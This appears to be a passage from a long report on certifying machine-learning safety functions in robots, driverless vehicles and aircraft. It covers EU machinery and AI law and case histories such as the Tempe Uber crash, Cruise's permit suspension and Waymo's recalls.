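A gentler response makes false alarms less disruptive. The National Academies recommend combining more cautious driving with further sensing, so after an alarm the car might slow down and leave more room until it has a better view. It then needs to brake fully only if the danger is confirmed. This allows a more sensitive alarm threshold, but the safety claim then depends on the monitor, the planner and the other sensors together. The team has to test them together, including cases where the alarm comes too late for a gentle response.

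### What an assessor can count

A property directly supports a safety claim when its measured value is used to calculate harm. The monitor's catch rate qualifies if the fallback works in time and the team has measured the blind spots that the monitor shares with the system it checks. If the rate falls from 90% to 80%, the car misses twice as many people. Robustness to a specified change, such as a given loss of contrast, also qualifies, as does calibration when the car uses the probabilities to decide when to brake.

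For a large network, sensible-looking attribution maps do not justify lowering the estimated death rate. A reviewer can read all of a small decision tree, but an attribution map covers only one image and may not reflect how the network produced its output. Explainability is useful for helping engineers find faults, which they then have to confirm, fix and measure in other ways.

A team that uses good tools to look for shortcuts its detector has learned will probably build a safer detector than a team that doesn't, so an assessor should give it some credit, of the same kind as for a careful code review. Both are evidence about the development process, and nobody yet knows how much risk looking for shortcuts removes.

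The direct evidence also depends on the development process, because the monitor's 90% catch rate, like the detector's own test score, is only as trustworthy as the maker's records of data, testing and versions. Retraining the detector will change what it misses, and the monitor may then catch a smaller share of those misses.

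## Certifying robots that learn

Unlike the Hamburg car, a driverless warehouse truck can stop for anything in its path, so no part of it needs to distinguish people from objects. Makers can certify many robots that use machine learning on this basis. The learned software perceives and plans, while a conventional safety function, which assessors can check by established methods, protects people.

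### Safety functions that do not learn

The European Union's new machinery law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), defines a safety function as one that carries out a measure to remove or reduce a risk, and whose failure could increase that risk. Suppose a neural network guides a robot arm that picks parcels out of a bin. If the network misjudges a grip, the arm crushes a parcel. The arm could also hit a worker, and the company that installs it has to prevent this without relying on the network.

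A robot arm can work safely near people in several ways. With a protective stop, the arm halts when someone crosses a light curtain. With speed and separation monitoring, it slows down as a person approaches and stops before the gap becomes too small. With force limits, it may touch people but cannot press or strike hard enough to injure them. ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, covers the robot in its first part and the complete application in its second. The application matters because a force that is harmless when the arm holds a cardboard box can be lethal when it holds a knife. The 2025 edition added the force and pressure limits that ISO had previously published separately.

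Another standard, ISO 13849, rates how reliable a safety function is, on a scale of performance levels from PL a to PL e. At PL d, roughly equivalent to SIL 2, the function must fail dangerously less than once in a million hours on average. The rating depends on the quality of the components, whether the system has a second channel and how well it detects its own faults.

If the network commands the arm to swing at full speed towards a worker, the safety controller overrides it. The assessor therefore needs only proof that the network cannot bypass or alter the safety function, not a lifecycle for the network. European Union law makes this a requirement by prohibiting a machine from changing its own settings or rules, even while it is learning, if the change could create a hazard.

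### What a scanner costs in speed and space

A warehouse truck typically carries a safety laser scanner, which sweeps a beam across the floor ahead and triggers the brakes if anything enters a defined area, the protective field. The field has to be at least as long as the truck's stopping distance:

L = vt + v²/(2a) + m,

where v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes act, a the deceleration and m a margin for measurement error and worn brakes. Suppose the delay is 0.3 seconds and the margin 0.3 metres. The truck brakes at only 1 m/s², because harder braking would throw off its load.

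| Speed | Length of protective field |
|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.58 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 1.10 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 1.88 m |
| 2.0 m/s | 2.90 m |

At 2 m/s, about 7 km/h, the truck needs 2.9 metres of clear floor. If a worker can step out from behind a rack 1.1 metres ahead, the truck has to pass that rack at 1 m/s. On a 100-metre route with five such places, each requiring 6 metres of slow driving, the trip takes 65 seconds instead of 50, not counting the time lost changing speed. The warehouse would need 13 trucks to do the work of 10. It could instead move the walkways so that nobody can appear within 2.9 metres, but this takes another 1.8 metres of floor at every rack.

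The truck also stops for loose plastic wrap, and it has to shrink the protective field whenever it picks up a pallet, because the pallet is in the way, so it approaches slowly. A learned camera system can reduce these delays without becoming a safety function. If it recognises a worker 15 metres away and steers around her, the scanner rarely has to intervene. The scanner still stops the truck in time if the camera system misses her, though the braking is abrupt.

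### When the machine has to recognise a person

An excavator on a construction site cannot stop for every object, because it has to push its bucket into the ground and is surrounded by heaps of soil, pipes and other machines. To work without a driver or a fence, it needs a safety function that can tell a person from a heap of soil. That requires a learned detector, or something equally hard to specify, so the excavator raises the same difficulties as the Hamburg car.

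A performance level doesn't show whether such a detector is good enough, because the one-in-a-million figure for PL d covers faults in the equipment, and a detector can miss a person when all its equipment is working. But the figure gives an idea of the reliability of a conventional safety function. If the excavator encounters a person ten times an hour and its detector misses one person in 1,000, there will be a dangerous miss every 100 hours on average. To keep the rate below one dangerous miss in a million hours, the detector must miss fewer than one person in ten million. Showing this by the 3/n rule takes 30 million encounters without a miss, or three million hours of work.

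Engineers are working on other kinds of evidence. *Dependable Person Detection*, a white paper from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, describes a safety lifecycle for industrial person detection, from requirements and data collection to performance evaluation and ways to reduce the remaining risk. The institute is also building a prototype camera system, described in *PROTECT*, that distinguishes people from other objects. It is meant to be more efficient than a light barrier, which stops the machine for anything that crosses it. A draft standard for sensors that protect people, *prEN IEC 62998-1:2026* (iTeh Standards, 2026), links a sensor's performance to the existing SIL and PL scales.

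Companies already sell learned person detectors, but mainly as warning systems. The German company LUIS offers a deep-learning camera with adjustable warning zones, certified under the German test scheme GS-Bau-70, but that certificate is not a performance level. According to All About Industries' *Prevent Accidents With AI-Supported Sensor Solution*, the German sensor maker SICK sells software that classifies people in camera images so that a mobile machine can give selective warnings. As with SMIRK, a human driver can still avoid a person the system misses.

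Some newer sensors have safety ratings. New Equipment Digest's *Sonair's ADAR One Becomes First 3D Sensor Certified for Human-Robot Safety* reports a rating of SIL 2 and PL d for Sonair's sensor, and SICK's safeVisionary2 camera has PL c, according to Drives & Controls' *First 3D ToF camera opens up a new dimension in safety*. Both protect a three-dimensional space rather than the scanner's flat plane, which helps when a worker leans over a conveyor. But neither rating is known to cover a learned function that recognises people. As of late 2026, no maker seems to have publicly announced a SIL or performance level for a learned person detector used to protect people, though one may have obtained such a rating without much publicity.

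### Robots that fall when they stop

A warehouse truck poses little danger once it has stopped. A walking humanoid robot stays upright only because its motors constantly correct its balance, so cutting the power makes it fall. If a 1.7-metre robot topples like a uniform pole from five degrees off vertical, it reaches the floor in about 1.2 seconds, and its head lands at about 25 km/h. A real robot might buckle at the knees instead, but either way it could badly hurt a person standing next to it.

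European Union law requires machinery, including humanoid robots, to be stable enough not to fall over during use, and an interruption of the power supply must not create a hazard. If the state of the art makes an objective unattainable, the maker has to come as close to it as possible. A humanoid's maker might rely on this provision, but the law does not specify how close the maker must come.

The robot could stay balanced on the spot or kneel before its motors switch off, but either way its balance controller becomes part of the safety function. Developers often train these controllers by trial and error in simulation. Keeping learned software separate from conventional protection worked for the truck but is not possible here. The maker needs either a balance controller that an assessor will accept or a way to keep people out of reach.

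Keeping people away takes a lot of room. Suppose the robot needs 0.3 seconds to react and two seconds to kneel. At 1.6 metres a second, the walking speed that safety engineers usually assume, a person covers 3.7 metres in that time. With the robot's height added, a sensor has to detect the person at least 5.4 metres away for the robot to be safely down before anyone is within its reach. This is manageable in a fenced area, but a main attraction of humanoids is that they could work in places designed for people.

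Most robot standards assume a machine that is fixed in place or stable when it stands still, as IEEE (2025), the engineers' association, notes in a report on humanoids. BSI gives the detailed reasons in its notice of a proposal for a new standard:

| Standard | What it covers | Why a factory humanoid does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots and their applications | Leaves out the risks of moving around |
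| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks | Excludes machines that balance actively |
| ISO 13482 | Personal care robots | Does not cover industrial sites |

The proposed standard, ISO 25785-1, will set safety requirements for industrial robots that balance actively, whether on legs or wheels. It will not cover household robots or hazards from loads such as molten metal. Companies were already using actively balancing robots, according to the original proposal circulated by ISO. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, according to *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* by Novanta, a component supplier in the working group. That would mean publication around mid-2028. In June 2026 ISO listed the document as a committee draft, an early stage at which the requirements can still change considerably. A European version has been in preparation since January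 2026, according to DIN.

Other standards under development will not fill the gap in the meantime. ISO has a separate working draft for industrial mobile robots, but it excludes robots that balance actively. According to ANSI, the American standards body, the US standard for industrial mobile robots (R15.08) gained a third part in 2026 on the duties of companies that use the robots.

### The Machinery Regulation and "self-evolving" behaviour

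The Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027, a date that RISE's *How the EU Machinery Regulation will affect your business* still gave in autumn 2026. Part A of the regulation's first annex lists the categories that need third-party assessment. They include safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, and machinery with a built-in safety system of this kind. For the machinery, the third party assesses only the built-in system. The parcel-picking arm and the warehouse truck are in neither category, because their networks don't perform a safety function. A learned person detector that stops an excavator may well be in one of them, and so may a learned balance controller.

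The regulation also requires the European Commission to put a category in Part A if it presents a serious risk and meets at least one further condition. These conditions include a lack of harmonised standards (standards that the EU recognises as a way of showing compliance) and uncertainty about how to assess the risks of a new technology. EU law therefore treats the lack of an accepted method as a reason to involve an outside assessor, not to ban the product. But the assessor has no accepted method either. The law requires that errors in the control system's logic not lead to hazardous situations, and no learned detector can meet this requirement if every missed person counts as such an error. The assessor has to decide what the state of the art allows.

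Nobody has officially settled what "self-evolving" means. Makers usually train a detector and freeze its parameters before installing it, so in the ordinary sense of the word it does not evolve in use. But Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that such a detector evolved during training and that the effects appear in operation, so most learned safety components would need third-party assessment. Intertek sells these assessments and so has an interest in this broader reading. Still, the broader reading fits the purpose of the law better, because the risks of a frozen detector are just as hard to assess as those of one that keeps learning.

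The choice of definition may make little practical difference for person detectors, because they are also listed in Part B of the annex. Makers of Part B products can avoid third-party assessment only by following harmonised standards that cover the product. The Machinery Regulation has no harmonised standards for AI yet, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a report by the French occupational-safety body EUROGIP. The definition matters more for other learned safety functions, such as the humanoid's balance controller.

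The Commission's official guide is supposed to clarify such questions, but the four chapters released in the autumn of 2026 included ones on seats and restraints and on vibration. The editors had not yet fully approved the draft on AI safety functions, and the explanations of autonomous mobile machines were unfinished, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, updated on 11 November. Makers of learned safety components therefore had about ten weeks before the regulation applied, and no official interpretation of the term that determines how their products must be approved.

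Four European industry associations had foreseen this. In *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (September 2025), they asked for the third-party requirement to start at least 24 months after the guide settled the matter. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) opposed any delay. The associations dropped the request from an updated paper in March 2026 without giving a reason, according to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*.

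### The AI Act's requirements, postponed and moved

Until 2026, a learned safety component in a machine was due to come under two EU laws, the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act, which sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems. The Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery to a different section of the AI Act's list of product laws, so the Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems no longer apply to machinery directly. KAN, which represents German occupational safety interests in standardisation, describes the change as a late amendment that was contentious for a long time.

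The requirements are due to return through the Machinery Regulation, to which the Commission must add rules that reflect the AI Act's provisions, including those on risk management, training data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. These rules must apply by 2 August 2028, so for up to 18 months after January 2027, assessors may have to judge learned safety functions without specific legal requirements for the training data. According to the legal text reproduced in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, a system that follows recognised standards under the AI Act counts as meeting the new AI requirements until the EU recognises AI standards under the Machinery Regulation.

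The European Union gives late standards as one reason for postponing its rules for high-risk AI in general. In this case, the lack of agreed methods delayed the AI rules, so makers can still sell the machines if they meet the requirements that already apply.

Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, object that this leaves workers' protection uncertain. They imagine a forklift with AI emergency braking that fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind some boxes. Neither the driver nor a safety representative has a record that would show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault.

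The Machinery Regulation partly addresses them. Machines with self-evolving safety software must record data on their safety-related decisions, and the data must be kept for a year. However, the records are required only so that makers can prove compliance to a national authority that requests them. This provision gives the driver and the safety representative no right to see them. If "self-evolving" excludes frozen networks, the forklift in the example may not need such records.

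### Robots and road vehicles compared

A warehouse truck at 2 m/s needs learned recognition far less than a car at 60 km/h does. With equally hard braking, the car's braking distance is about 70 times the truck's. The Hamburg car must start braking about 27 metres before it reaches a pedestrian. On most city streets something is always that close, so the car would hardly move if it stopped for every object.

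A factory can also keep the public out and train the people who work there. Under EU law, autonomous mobile machines must, where relevant, have a function that lets a supervisor watch them remotely and stop them, and they must not run when that function is switched off. Robots lose these advantages when they move into public places. According to the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023), the regulation covers road vehicles that have no type-approval law of their own, but not the risks of driving them on public roads.

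Robots are harder to certify than cars in other respects. A car does one job, while the same robot arm may stack boxes in one factory and weld in another, and each application needs its own risk assessment. Developers of general-purpose robots hope to give them new tasks by spoken instruction. This is hard to reconcile with the EU's requirement that an autonomous machine with self-evolving behaviour not act beyond its "defined task and movement space". A maker could define the task very broadly, but it would then have to assess every hazard within that definition, including the risk of injury when someone asks the robot to pass a knife.

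Small production runs add to the difficulty. About 98% of machinery companies in the EU are small or medium-sized, according to the same preamble, under which assessors should consider charging them lower fees. If approving a learned detector cost a hypothetical €500,000, that would be €5 per car for a carmaker selling 100,000 cars and €25,000 per machine for a company selling 20 excavators.

A small maker can't rely on operating experience either. Its 20 excavators, each working 16 hours a day, would need almost 26 years to complete the three million hours calculated above. Waymo could collect 271 million miles of evidence about its own cars, but a company with 20 machines depends much more on a development method that assessors already accept.

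## What has in fact delayed or allowed approvals

Authorities that insist on a prescribed development process have approved the fewest learned systems, as expected if the missing lifecycle blocks certification. Aviation authorities also cite the process when they explain delays. But regulators who have stopped driverless cars have mostly cited what the cars did on the road or what the company failed to tell them.

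| | Before use | Learned systems by late 2026 | Main reasons for delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil aviation | Development assurance, stricter for more critical functions | No neural network publicly known to be certified for a flight-critical function | No accepted method at the higher levels |
| European roads | Type approval, with an audit and tests | Motorway driving with a person on call; valet parking; driverless vehicles in small series | Legal limits on numbers and places; cost and weak demand |
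| American roads | Self-certification to standards that don't cover driving software; permits in some states | Thousands of driverless taxis on city streets | Crashes, poor disclosure and faults discovered in service |

### Aviation's short list

In 2020 Airbus finished a series of tests in which an A350 airliner taxied, took off and landed by image recognition, with pilots on board. Six years later, no authority seems to have publicly certified a neural network to do this in service. A manufacturer would need evidence at a higher level than DAL C, the highest level that the aviation committee's draft standard covers. That draft was still unpublished in October 2026.

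The closest thing to an AI-based system that aviation has accepted is ACAS X, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its advice comes from a large table of numbers that a computer calculated by optimisation, so engineers didn't write the individual entries. But the system has only a few inputs, and engineers specified both the model of how aircraft move and the penalties that the computer had to minimise. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts it under an equipment standard for that one function, much as authorities accept Kalman filters.

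The FAA is more flexible about evidence when a failure would do less harm. In 2022 it certified Matternet's M2, a small delivery drone that carries no passengers but could still kill someone on the ground. The agency relied largely on flight tests of the drone's durability and reliability instead of the detailed software evidence that an airliner needs.

Aviation is therefore the best evidence that a missing method delays certification. The committee has spent seven years on the draft because the existing software standard does not fit trained models. Still, airliners already have pilots, and conventional autopilots have used radio signals to land them for decades. Makers gain much less from a learned landing system than a taxi company gains from removing the driver, so they may have applied for few approvals.

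### German approvals and weak demand

In December 2021 the German vehicle authority approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, a conditionally automated system that drives the car but requires a person to take over when asked. The approval was under UN Regulation No. 157, which requires tests and an audit of the manufacturer's safety management but does not require a particular lifecycle for machine learning. BMW obtained a similar approval in 2024. The authority also approved a driverless parking service at Stuttgart airport in 2022.

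At first, Drive Pilot could be used only on motorways at up to 60 km/h, which in practice meant in traffic jams. Three years later the authority allowed 95 km/h, in the right-hand lane behind another vehicle. The driver could look away from the road and had about ten seconds to respond to a request to take over. At 95 km/h the car travels 264 metres in that time and must handle anything that happens on the way, so Mercedes fitted backup steering, brakes and power supply.

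In January 2026 Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of its revised S-Class because few customers wanted it and it was expensive to build. BMW reportedly dropped its own system from the revised 7 Series. No authority had withdrawn approval from either company.

The difficulty of proving safety probably contributed to this failure, even though it looks purely commercial. Restricting the system to motorways, which have no pedestrians or cyclists, and to low speeds behind another car made the driving task easier. That helped Mercedes make its case to the authority, but it also left customers with an option costing about €6,000 that was useful mainly in heavy traffic. The UN rules have allowed speeds of up to 130 km/h since 2023, so regulation was no longer what limited Drive Pilot to 95 km/h. Mercedes would have needed better technology, stronger evidence or both to go faster.

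### American self-certification, exemptions and permits

The federal standards to which American makers certify their vehicles cover equipment such as brakes, lights and mirrors. As of March 2026 no federal regulation covered automated driving, according to Sidley, so the software that recognises pedestrians needs no federal approval. The missing standard leaves American makers with one less requirement to meet, whereas in Europe or in aviation it can hold up an approval.

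The missing standard may be a result of the missing methods. Sidley notes that federal law requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective, which a safety case is not. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, acknowledged how hard it is to develop a standard, objective measure of perception. The board also found that NHTSA had no assessment protocols for automated driving. NHTSA invited developers to submit voluntary safety reports but did not evaluate them. Only 16 developers had submitted one, while 62 held testing permits in California.

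Federal law does restrict vehicles that lack equipment required by the standards. The maker needs an exemption, which can cover at most 2,500 vehicles a year. In 2020 NHTSA granted the first exemption for a driverless vehicle to Nuro, whose delivery robot had no side mirrors or ordinary windscreen. Waymo doesn't need an exemption because its cars have conventional controls, and replacing the driver does not itself require federal permission.

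Congress is considering the SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in February 2026, which would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and replace state-by-state rules with a federal framework. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the new UN rules into its own.

For now, approval depends heavily on the state. California requires permits, and its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approves the conditions in which each company may operate. On 21 November 2025, the DMV allowed Waymo to expand to more of the state, including San Diego and Sacramento. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* shows that the company then had to ask a second regulator, the state's utilities commission, to approve an updated passenger safety plan.

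Under rules California added in 2026, autonomous vehicle companies must answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds and direct their cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of an official request, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Police can also cite the companies for their cars' traffic violations. These rules cover cars in service and don't require a particular way of training their software.

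By November 2026, Waymo operated in 15 American cities (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*) and had a fleet of 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Under the European limit of 1,500 cars of one type a year, a company would need three years to put that many on the road. NHTSA opened an investigation a day after Tesla launched its Cybercab in Austin (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*).

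### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system, and an employee sat at the wheel to take over if necessary. From the recorded data, NTSB investigators worked out what the system did in the last six seconds:

- **5.6 seconds before impact**, the radar detected the woman, and the system classified her as a vehicle.
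- **Over the next four seconds**, the classification kept changing between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle. After each change the software discarded its record of where she had been, so it usually predicted that she would stay where she was or move along the next lane.
- **1.2 seconds before impact**, the system recognised that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, because it was worried about false alarms and expected the operator to step in.
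- **0.2 seconds before impact**, the wait ended. The system could no longer avoid the crash within its braking limits, so by design it sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown.

The car hit her at 39 mph. It was 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before impact and could have stopped in about 42 metres, even with the limits Uber had set on how hard and how suddenly it could brake. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds.

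The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and not guarding against the complacency that comes from watching a machine that usually works. It traced all three to an "inadequate safety culture". The Uber division had no safety department or dedicated safety manager. It had also stopped putting a second operator in each car, and had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference. Volvo's simulations suggested that this braking system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. The NTSB also listed the pedestrian's drug impairment and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors.

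The changing classifications show how unreliable perception can be, and an accepted lifecycle for machine learning might have helped with that. But the decisions to discard the woman's track and to delay braking were ordinary design choices, which engineers could have examined with existing methods. Uber also knew about the hazard. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks, and it used motorised dummies to train them for this. Yet the software was not designed to expect such crossings. A team following the V-model should have turned this known hazard into a software requirement.

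Uber later simulated the crash with software from September 2018, six months after the accident. In the simulation, the car recognised the woman as a pedestrian at 88 metres and began to brake more than four seconds before the original time of impact. Uber ran this test itself, on an accident its engineers had studied closely, so the result isn't strong evidence that the new software was safe in general. But it suggests that Uber could have prevented this death without a new theory of how to develop neural networks.

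No certifier had approved the car. Installing the driving system did not violate any federal standard, and neither did disabling the Volvo's emergency braking, because no standard required emergency braking. Arizona did not require developers to apply before testing with a person in the car. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require an application, and that NHTSA make the voluntary safety reports mandatory and evaluate them.

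### Cruise's permits and what it disclosed

Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, had California's permission to carry passengers without a driver. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). The car stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath. It dragged her another 20 feet at up to 7 mph, according to the DMV letter reported by The Drive.

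On 24 October 2023, the California DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits, effective immediately (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). According to InsideEVs, the department had concluded from the vehicles' performance that they were not safe for the public. It had already asked Cruise to halve its fleet after an incident with a fire truck.

The suspension order also cited a meeting the day after the crash, in which Cruise did not disclose the vehicle's attempt to pull over. The California DMV found that this omission put the public at risk and made it harder to evaluate the vehicles in time.

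Cruise later published a summary of an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Staff had played, or tried to play, a 45-second video of the whole event for officials, but transmission problems kept some officials from seeing the dragging, and nobody from Cruise mentioned it aloud. The law firm found no intent to deceive and blamed poor leadership, uncoordinated processes and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials. The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission also opened investigations, according to Fortune (2024).

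A better development process might have prevented the second injury. Pulling over after a crash is usually sensible because it clears the lane, but a hazard analysis should cover the case where someone is under the car. The lack of an agreed method for machine learning did not prevent Cruise from considering that case, and it had nothing to do with what the company told the DMV. What a company tells the authority matters even more where the authority relies on a safety case written by the manufacturer.

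General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. The suspension had kept Cruise from running a commercial driverless service in its home market for more than a year, so the effect of its safety failures on the decision can't be fully separated from the effect of its costs.

### Waymo's repeated recalls

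Waymo has a strong record of avoiding injuries on city streets, but it has struggled to fix certain faults. A Waymo recall usually means new software for cars the company operates itself.

| Date | Action | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Recall of over 3,000 vehicles | Passing stopped school buses |
| May 2026 | Recall of over 3,000 vehicles | Driving into standing water |
| June 2026 | Recall of 3,871 vehicles | Entering closed freeway construction zones |
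| 9 November 2026 | NHTSA announces a review of the school-bus fix, covering 2,895 vehicles | Further incidents after the fix |
| 11 November 2026 | California bans Waymo from its freeways | Construction zones and a police traffic break |
| 19 November 2026 | Two recalls covering the fleet of 4,488 | Closed freeway lanes; officers directing traffic |

The Austin school district documented 19 school bus safety violations by Waymo cars, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. In one, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Waymo said it had finished updating its cars in November 2025, but NHTSA found that most of the incidents happened after that. The company says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations around school buses since March 2026. The NTSB is also investigating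 the cars' behaviour around school buses, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. NHTSA is separately investigating a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica.

The construction-zone fault also returned. Waymo's internal safety committee began reviewing six incidents on 20 April, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*. In May the company stopped using freeways in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami, a day after suspending all service in four other cities because of extreme weather and flooding (SFist, 2026). Thirteen construction-zone incidents led to the June recall, the sixth for Waymo's fleet, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*

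According to the recall notice, the car may have failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Waymo returned to freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. On 5 November three of its cars entered an active construction zone near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. California imposed its ban five days later.

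These incidents come closest to showing that the lack of an accepted method causes practical problems. There is no accepted way to decide how much testing a learned driving system needs after a change, or which earlier results still apply. Waymo evidently thought its fixes were good enough, but at least some of them weren't. However, the recall notice does not establish whether the fault lay in a trained network, in hand-written rules or in how they interact. Fixes to conventional software can also fail, so these recalls don't prove that machine learning was responsible.

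California has banned Waymo's autonomous vehicles from state freeways until the company shows that it has taken "effective corrective actions", according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. The state did not ask how Waymo had developed the software, and the department has not publicly set a required number of test miles or a pass mark. Waymo can still test on freeways elsewhere with safety drivers, and might use the results to argue for lifting the ban.

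The department could not have found the problem in Waymo's crash statistics, because the company's comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways and the construction-zone incidents caused no reported collisions or injuries. It acted on a dangerous pattern before anyone was hurt, which is better than waiting for data on deaths. The recall about officers directing traffic, however, followed a collision. A Waymo car had obeyed an officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

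### The retreat that SafeTRANS described

In its roadmap, SafeTRANS links the difficulty of assuring AI to the car industry's "broad retreat from highly autonomous driving". It argues that inadequate methods reduce public acceptance, and that companies then lose markets. The text largely dates from 2021, before most of Waymo's expansion.

The industry did retreat from self-driving cars. Uber sold its self-driving division at the end of 2020. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in October 2022, and Cruise lost its permits about five weeks before SafeTRANS published the roadmap. Ford said that profitable, fully autonomous vehicles on a large scale were still a long way off, and that it preferred to invest in driver assistance. Showing that the cars were safe would have taken part of that time, but Ford also had to build them and make money from them.

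Every company lacked an accepted lifecycle, so this cannot by itself explain why Waymo expanded and the others left. It could still have made the work more expensive for all of them, since each had to invent its own methods and persuade others to trust them. Alphabet, Waymo's parent, could afford this for many years. If so, the missing lifecycle helped limit the business to companies with a great deal of money, but it didn't stop driverless cars.

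The SafeTRANS roadmap's explanation fits Europe better, where Mercedes and BMW obtained approval and then found too little demand for what they could offer. It is still incomplete, because Mercedes' customers could decide that the technology was too expensive for driving in traffic jams even if they trusted it.

### Deployment without certification

Waymo's deployments show that a company can run driverless taxis where the law does not require a federal authority to assess the software first. This is compatible with the view that certification is blocked, because an assessor who had to certify the pedestrian detector might still have no agreed basis for doing so.

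The objection to using the American fleet as proof is fair. California's permits are a form of approval before use, but they are not type approval, and a permit for an area does not establish that a detector meets a stated requirement. The German approvals are better evidence, because an authority examined the system before it went on sale. They show that certification was possible for a car on a motorway with a person on call, but this does not establish that it is possible for a driverless taxi among pedestrians. The EU still allows such taxis only in small series.

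No European authority seems to have publicly rejected driverless taxis for lack of an accepted lifecycle. Such a refusal would strengthen the objection. Some refusals may have gone unreported, because makers rarely announce failed applications, and they may not apply at all when they expect to fail. Public records of approvals and suspensions therefore probably understate how often missing methods keep a product off the market.

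A comparison of the three regimes also cannot isolate the effect of the development rules, because they differ in other ways. An airliner may carry 200 people and cannot stop in mid-air, so aviation authorities would have reason to be stricter even if everyone agreed on a method. The United States has large cities with wide roads and dry weather, and investors willing to fund years of losses. American law has let manufacturers certify their own vehicles since long before anyone trained a neural network to drive, and it relies heavily on recalls and lawsuits after sale, while European law requires more checks before sale.

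The American result also depends heavily on one company, Waymo. Without it, the United States would have had much smaller driverless fleets in 2026 under the same rules.
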